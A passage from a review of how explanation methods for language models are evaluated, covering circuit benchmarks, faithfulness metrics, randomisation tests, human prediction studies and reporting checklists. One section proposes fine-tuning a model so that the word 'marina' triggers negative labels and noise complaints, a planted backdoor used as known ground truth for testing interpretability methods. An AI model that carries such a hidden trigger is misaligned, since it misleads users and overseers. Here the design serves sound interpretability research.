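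Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a set of directions from examples of the expected behaviour, scored highest overall. For the position of the correct option in easier science questions, it averaged 76% across Gemma-2's layers, compared with 63% for a selection of ordinary neurons and 54% for sparse autoencoder features. For the continent of a city, the figures were 75%, 66% and 64%. As in AxBench, sparse autoencoder features scored lower than a simpler alternative. DAS's high score is less surprising, because it is trained directly to maximise the benchmark's score.

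No method reliably found the carried one. Results on Gemma-2 were at chance, and Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not compute sums by carrying. A low score in this track may therefore be due to a flaw in the method or to a wrong hypothesis about the model.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report the results of other teams that competed on the benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. A combination of four circuit-finding methods raised the best performance ratio for GPT-2 on the names task from 2.30 to 2.43. Another entry discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples. It did well on most tasks, but its distance on colour questions with Llama was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 of the best earlier method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since used the circuit track to test a replacement for integrated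 gradients.

MIB's tasks all have short answers that the researchers know in advance, so the benchmark tests language models in situations where they work much like classifiers. Its rankings may not hold when a model writes a summary or a story. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that circuits may capture only part of a model's computation.

Finding a circuit does not explain what its parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for AI agents that try to explain the parts. The benchmark takes its correct explanations from short programs that researchers wrote and then built into small transformers. For circuits that a model has learned by itself, there are still no known correct explanations to compare the agents' answers against.

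### Keeping the same amount of text

Zhao and Shan (2024) proposed a gentler alternative to deletion for language models. It keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a word with a score of 0.8 survives in 80% of the runs. If $\Delta_0$ is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the intact text and for a blank one, the two scores are

$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0},\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

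$\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ is the same distance when the software keeps words with these probabilities, and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ is the distance when it removes them with these probabilities. Higher is better for both.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that a method can raise its sufficiency simply by giving every word a high score, because more of the text is then kept. The table shows this effect for Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews.

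| Source of the scores | Average number of words kept | Original sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random numbers came second of eight. Over all eight sets of scores, the rank correlation between words kept and sufficiency is 0.83.

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

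$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

If a method gives two words scores of 0.81 and 0.09, it keeps 45% of the text on average. With $\alpha=\frac12$ the scores become 0.9 and 0.3, so it keeps 60%, and the ranking of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

When the methods were compared on equal amounts of text, random numbers ranked last in sufficiency on the film reviews for both Llama and Mistral. Attention and Value Zeroing rose from the bottom to the top two places. Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of blanking out each word's representation, takes about 45 seconds per review, while attention takes 0.3 seconds.

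The correction worked less well for comprehensiveness. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, random numbers ranked first of nine on one model and second on the other, so the metric is a poor guide to the methods ranked below them. Huang and Chan also ran the ordinary deletion test, which ranked random numbers last on average for Llama and second to last for Mistral.

Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own attribution method. It scores each input token by its similarity to the token from which the model predicts the next one, multiplied by the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but this is weak evidence that it is the better method. On one model, its lead comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions where scores are several times higher than on the other datasets. Without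 BoolQ, its average is 0.550, below Value Zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552), a gradient-based method. Huang and Chan also used the same metrics to choose the number of layers for each dataset and model. When the models wrote free-form answers to questions about stories, Grad-ELLM ranked seventh of nine methods on one model and sixth on the other.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) equalises the amount of text more simply. It compares single-word explanations with phrases, and removes the same number of distinct tokens for each. Otherwise, the phrases would have an advantage because they contain more words.

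### Randomisation tests

A faithful explanation must depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this to test heat maps for image classifiers:

1. Compute the heat map for a picture.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random ones and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the layer below as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
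4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back to the input, hardly did. They still outlined the objects, much as a simple edge detector would, although the network could no longer recognise anything.

Failing this test is a serious problem for a method, but passing it proves little, because a method that returned random noise would pass. Binder and colleagues (2022) showed that uninformative maps can score very well. They also objected that when only the upper layers are randomised, strong activations from the lower layers still tend to dominate the output. A faithful map should then keep some resemblance to the original, but the test penalises that resemblance. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that some of the original results depended on the choice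 of task.

Heap and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to generative models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights, then measured how well automatically generated labels predicted where each feature was active. In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained ones.

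In the test for heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues compared two explanations of the same picture, whereas Heap and colleagues compared average quality scores for two separate autoencoders, whose features may have little in common. Their result is therefore mainly evidence against the quality score. A high score does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

The features an autoencoder finds in a random network can still be real, because even a random network passes on information about which words are in the text. An autoencoder can therefore find a real feature for the word "baseball". Learning would matter more for an abstract feature, such as one for sarcasm, but an average over thousands of features can hide this difference between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely reporting results for random networks as a baseline and measuring how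 abstract the features are.

### When methods and metrics disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen explanation methods contradict each other in their daily work. In a further study, many practitioners resolved such conflicts with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. Krishna and colleagues also proposed measures of agreement, several of which OpenXAI later adopted. The table applies four of these measures to two invented explanations of a loan decision. Each explanation lists the four most important features, with a plus sign if the feature counted towards approval.

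| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | income (+) | debt (−) | age (+) | rent (−) |
| LIME | income (+) | debt (+) | rent (−) | job (+) |

Three of the four features appear in both lists, so the feature agreement is 0.75. Income and debt have the same rank in both, so the rank agreement is 0.5. The sign agreement is also 0.5, because only income and rent appear in both with the same sign. Only income matches in both rank and sign, so the signed rank agreement is 0.25. Despite the high feature agreement, the two lists give opposite answers about whether debt counted against the applicant.

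Metrics also disagree with each other. Huang and Chan report nine sets of scores, one of them random, each averaged over five datasets. The rank correlation between sufficiency and comprehensiveness across these sets is 0.46 on one model and −0.34 on the other, so on the second model, methods that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. Rankings also change with the model, as Nishankar and colleagues found for image classifiers.

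One response is to test the metrics themselves. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) presents MetaQuantus, a framework for identifying reliable metrics. A reliable metric should give nearly the same result after a tiny change to the model or input, and a clearly different one after a change that destroys the explanation's basis. Checking this can expose a noisy metric without ground truth, but a steady metric can still measure the wrong thing. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) also evaluates metrics, together with explanation methods.

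Another common approach is to average several explanations. This can reduce noise, but if three gradient-based methods all miss the same thing, their average misses it too. Averaging can also remove disagreements that should remain. In the "spotless" and "immaculate" example, the best deletion ranking differs from the best insertion ranking because the classifier treats the two words as interchangeable. A hotel owner needs the deletion ranking to find which words she would have to remove to lower the score, and the insertion ranking to find the shortest extract that keeps the score high.

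## What a shared benchmark would need to cover

No existing benchmark compares explanation methods on a classifier and a generator while holding everything but the task constant. Failures researchers have already found suggest what such a benchmark should require.

| Requirement | Failure it would reveal | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A stated explanation target and input unit | Two methods seem to disagree but explain different numbers or score different units | Input units concern input attribution only; every method should state what it explains |
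| Repeated runs with reported variance | A difference due to chance looks like an effect | Every method |
| Known causes planted in the model or data | A convincing explanation misses what the model used | Methods that claim to identify causes of an output |
| Random and trivial baselines | A method scores well without using any information about the model | Every method, with a different baseline for each family |
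| Several architectures | A method works on one network and fails on the next | Mainly methods that read a network's internals |
| Computation used | A method wins because it runs the model far more often | Every method |
| A task for a stated audience | People like an explanation but cannot use it | Every method, including social transparency |

Fixing the target and the unit would settle many apparent disagreements. If two attribution methods rank the words of a hotel review differently, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same number and score the same units, then comparing the baselines and the ways of removing a word, and finally rerunning both methods with more computation. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a disagreement between the methods.

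Repeated runs have to cover several sources of randomness. The model may sample a new summary each time, LIME draws new altered texts, and sparse autoencoders depend on their random starting weights. A benchmark should vary these separately, because averaging over more summaries does not reduce the variation from the other two.

Computation matters more for generators than for classifiers. To explain a fixed summary, a plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. LIME with 1,000 altered reviews takes 1,000 forward passes, or about 40,000 if the model has to write a new 40-token summary each time. A fair benchmark would plot each method's score against the number of passes, so that readers can see when a method scores slightly higher but uses a hundred times the computation.

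### One model, two tasks and a planted cause

Suppose researchers fine-tune an open language model on hotel reviews, both to return a one-word sentiment label and to write a short summary. Whenever a training review contains the word "marina", they set the label to "negative" and begin the summary with a complaint about noise, whatever else the review says. "Marina" is then a known cause of both the label and the free text that the same network produces.

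The experiment would have five steps:

1. Check that the model learned the rule. On new reviews, replace "marina" with "harbour" and see whether the label changes and whether complaints about noise become rarer over, say, 20 sampled summaries. Keep only the reviews where the word matters in both tasks.
2. Train a control model on the same reviews, but assign the negative labels and noise complaints at random, so that "marina" predicts nothing.
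3. Fix the targets. For the label, this is the log probability of "negative". For the summary, it is the log probability of the opening complaint. Because the complaint comes first, no earlier sentence of the summary can take credit for it.
4. Run five methods, such as LIME, L-SHAP, integrated gradients, AttnLRP and attention weights, with words as the units in both tasks. Add random scores and a trivial method that always picks the rarest word.
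5. For each method, record how often "marina" is among the three highest-scoring words, and subtract the same figure for the control model.

Subtracting the control's rate lowers the score of methods that highlight unusual words whether or not the model uses them. A method that finds "marina" in 80% of reviews with the first model and 15% with the control scores 65 points. A method loses no points for also highlighting other words. Palikhe and colleagues point out that open-ended tasks such as summarisation may have several valid explanations.

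Suppose the five methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on labels and 2, 1, 5, 3, 4 on summaries. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 8, and the rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times8}{5\,(5^2-1)}=0.6$$

The two best methods on labels are also the two best on summaries, which would give a developer some reason to try them first. But 21 of the 120 possible orders of five methods give a correlation of 0.6 or more, so two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 17.5% of the time. With ten methods, that probability would fall below 5%. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with other planted words and other base models, and report how much the correlation varies.

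A rank correlation also does not show whether the methods still work. If five methods score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on labels and 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 on summaries, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every method has lost at least two thirds of its score. Conversely, if all five score close to 80 on both, tiny differences can reorder them and make the correlation low. The benchmark therefore has to include the scores as well as the ranks.

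Published results already allow a rough version of this comparison. Huang and Chan tested eight attribution methods and random scores on two models, using three datasets with labels and two with free text. When the eight methods are ranked by their average score on each kind of task, the rank correlations between labels and text are 0.43 and 0.12 for sufficiency on the two models, and −0.43 and −0.53 for comprehensiveness. Including the random scores would raise the sufficiency correlations to 0.60 and 0.38, only because random scores come last on both kinds of task. A benchmark should therefore report its random baseline but leave it out of the rank correlation.

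These low correlations do not prove that switching from labels to free text changes the rankings, because the material changed too. The labelled datasets are mostly film reviews, while the free-text ones are stories and biographies. The planted design uses the same reviews for both tasks, so it can separate the effect of the task from that of the material.

With small changes, the "marina" model could also test other families of methods. A counterfactual method should find that replacing "marina" removes the complaint. A written explanation should mention the word for the first model but not for the control. For training-data attribution, the researchers would plant the rule in a few known documents and check whether the method finds them. Each family's results belong in a separate table, because finding one word among 200 and finding one document among a million are not equally hard.

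### Tasks in which people predict or correct a model

Researchers distinguish two prediction tasks. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* describes forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, which Mayne and colleagues used, the task is to predict the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is safer for explanations in words, because an explanation such as "the guest was clearly unhappy" gives away the original review's label. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) presents one of several human-centred frameworks for evaluating explanation methods.

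In 2020, Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of test on classifiers of text and tabular data, using five types of explanation. The explanations clearly helped in only a few cases, such as LIME on tabular data. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports a study of a generative model, GPT-4. In it, 28 volunteers saw a question with the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a related yes-or-no question, with and without the model's explanation. The table shows their accuracy for four of the seven ways of producing the related question.

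| Related question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds relevant facts | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Replaces a key term | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Reverses an assumption | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| All seven types | 0.614 | 0.634 |

The overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. A study would need roughly 1,450 independent predictions in each condition to reliably detect an improvement from 61% to 66%. When the related question reversed an assumption, people were right less than half the time, even with the explanation.

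Their average confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In a survey of confidence or satisfaction, these explanations would have looked clearly successful. Such ratings measure plausibility, and a persuasive explanation can even make predictions worse. One participant read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others, concluded that the model would describe police work as dangerous, and was wrong. A benchmark should therefore score what people can do with an explanation and record their ratings separately, as a check for overconfidence.

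Predictions of free text are harder to test because nobody can guess a whole summary word for word. Researchers can instead ask about one property, such as whether the new summary will mention the lift. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the prediction test to generated text. They found that models' explanations helped users predict news summaries but left much room for improvement on medical suggestions. They suggest that the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones.

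In a correction task, people use the explanation to find and fix a fault. With the "marina" model, developers could examine 20 summaries to work out why so many complain about noise. One group would get explanations, a second none, and a third fluent explanations taken from other reviews. The third group would control for the possibility that any extra text might make people look more carefully. The researchers would count how many developers in each group name the right word and how many blame a harmless one, and measure how long they take.

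A version without people could use the training methods that Sarpong and Commey describe, which penalise a model for relying on features that experts have marked as irrelevant. If the explanation correctly shows what the model relies on, the penalty should steer the model away from the fault.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often have language models make the predictions. In the GPT-4 study, explanations improved accuracy by about 0.31 on average for a weaker model and 0.15 for a stronger one, compared with 0.02 for people. The comparison is rough, because the models also judged explanations from two other systems and seem to have been free to decline to guess. But on the questions that people answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

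*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) reports a reason to distrust tests in which a language model predicts a text classifier's outputs. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test cases, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given only the task description and class names, a language model scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so it must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes too. Explanations added little for three of the four language models tested, and the fourth did worse with them.

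Explanations of different quality sometimes received the same score. Two methods scored 0.712 for a classifier that had to tell dentists from physicians and surgeons, although one associated dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and the other listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against that class.

One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the language model has to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a trivial baseline that explains each prediction by naming its class. The baseline revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon", and it beat every other concept method even though it gave no information about how the classifier works. They recommend using more of the classifier's mistakes as test cases and always including a baseline that leaks the labels.

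A benchmark could still use language models if its designers first showed that the models rank explanation methods in the same order as people on the same task. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) proposes validating all automated metrics this way. The designers would have to repeat the validation for each task and audience, because a model that predicts like a student may not predict like a radiologist.

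### How often papers test explanations on people

Three surveys have counted such tests, with very different results.

| Survey | Papers examined | Share tested on people |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues, 2023 | About 300 from leading AI conferences | 1 in 5 |
| Suh and colleagues, 2025 | 18,254 from a citation database | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2026 | 617 from three machine learning conferences, 2023–2024 | 11% |

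The surveys counted different things, so these figures do not show a trend. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback". This left 253 papers, 128 of which had tested their explanations on people. The search terms did not include "user study", one of the most common names for such a test, so the true share is probably well above 0.7%. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%.

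Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model read the papers and answer 20 questions about each. In a manual check of 25 answers, 88% were right. The 12% error rate is about as large as the 11% they report, so their figure is also rough. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Still, all three surveys found that most papers on explanation methods do not test them on people.

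The tests that exist are often weak. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many studies recruited students although the explanations were meant for experts such as doctors or pilots. Others only asked participants whether a method was explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones.

Practitioners show a similar gap between satisfaction and evidence. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. About three quarters said the methods had helped moderately or significantly, but 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and only 12% had run a user study.

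### A checklist for attribution studies

Many of the requirements cost nothing except careful reporting. The checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in 2026 for additive attribution, which covers methods such as SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, has ten items in three groups:

- The question: the model and the number explained, the input units and how the study displays them, and the baseline.
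- The method: how it represents a missing feature, its path or sampling scheme, the axioms it satisfies, and its approximation error and random seeds.
- The evidence: a randomisation test, at least one metric each for faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that might apply.

A complete report can be short. One of the checklist's examples uses integrated gradients to explain, pixel by pixel, the logit of an image classifier's predicted class, with a blurred copy of the image as the baseline and 200 steps. The other example, a report on a credit model, includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71, so the scores may understate their joint effect. But it gives only a faithfulness metric and omits the stability metric that is also on the checklist. Since items can be missed even in the checklist's own examples, a benchmark should check submissions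 automatically and reject incomplete ones.

Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models an open problem, and their checklist would need additions to cover generated text. A study should also state whether it held the output fixed or resampled it, which sampling settings it used, and whether words the model had already generated could receive scores. When a prompt contains worked examples, the study should say whether it treated each example as one unit.

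Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a broader checklist of five points: a precise definition, a claim that an experiment could refute, a suitable test of faithfulness, a concrete use, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. It applies to counterfactuals and sparse features as well as attribution, and it covers the audience, which the ten-item list leaves out. Checklists make results comparable, but a study can satisfy either one and still present a bad explanation, so tests are still necessary.

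### Whether planted causes are realistic

A planted word is rare, has a strong effect and works alone, whereas natural causes are often spread over many words or lie in the tone or length of a text. A method that finds one odd word well might therefore score best on the benchmark and fail in practice. Sarpong and Commey note that the planted fault must also match the kind of fault the user wants to find. Fine-tuning may also store a rule differently from the long training that produced the model's other behaviour.

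Researchers can reduce this problem by planting several kinds of cause, such as a pair of words that matters only together, two interchangeable synonyms, and a property of the whole text. They can also make some causes weak. If a method's rank stays about the same across all of these, that rank is more likely to hold for natural causes.

A benchmark can also include natural causes. Karvonen and colleagues found some by editing real prompts, such as the function parameter names that changed the model's answer. The edits confirm that such a cause is real, but other causes in the same prompt may remain unknown, so planted causes are better for measuring what a method misses. Natural causes are better for checking that the results matter in practice. If the two kinds of test rank the methods differently, someone choosing a method for practical use should give more weight to the results on natural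 causes.

### One score or several

A single score is easy to read, and a ranking attracts competitors, but ranking methods by one score also rewards them for exploiting the metric. Random scores ranked above most real methods on one faithfulness metric, and naming the classes scored best on the test with hidden labels. Neither result required deliberate manipulation, and researchers who tune a method against a public score will find more such shortcuts.

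A benchmark that reports separate scores is harder to game, because a trick that raises one score often lowers another. Separate scores also show differences that an average would hide. *Explainable Generative AI* suggests comparing methods on three dimensions that may compete: how much they reveal about the generating mechanism, how well users understand them, and how accurately they reflect the model's behaviour. The review gives no procedure for measuring these dimensions, but the possible trade-off between them is a good reason not to add up their scores.

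A profile might show that one method finds the planted cause for 85% of labels and 60% of summaries but takes 1,000 passes, while another finds it for 70% of both and takes one pass. A developer investigating a single serious error in a classifier could use the first method, but a company that wants to monitor every summary it generates would need the second.

Researchers can advertise the column of a profile in which their method does best. The benchmark's organisers could counter this by running the methods themselves and publishing every column. They should also keep some planted causes secret and replace them regularly, because a method tuned to find "marina" may be of little use once the word changes.
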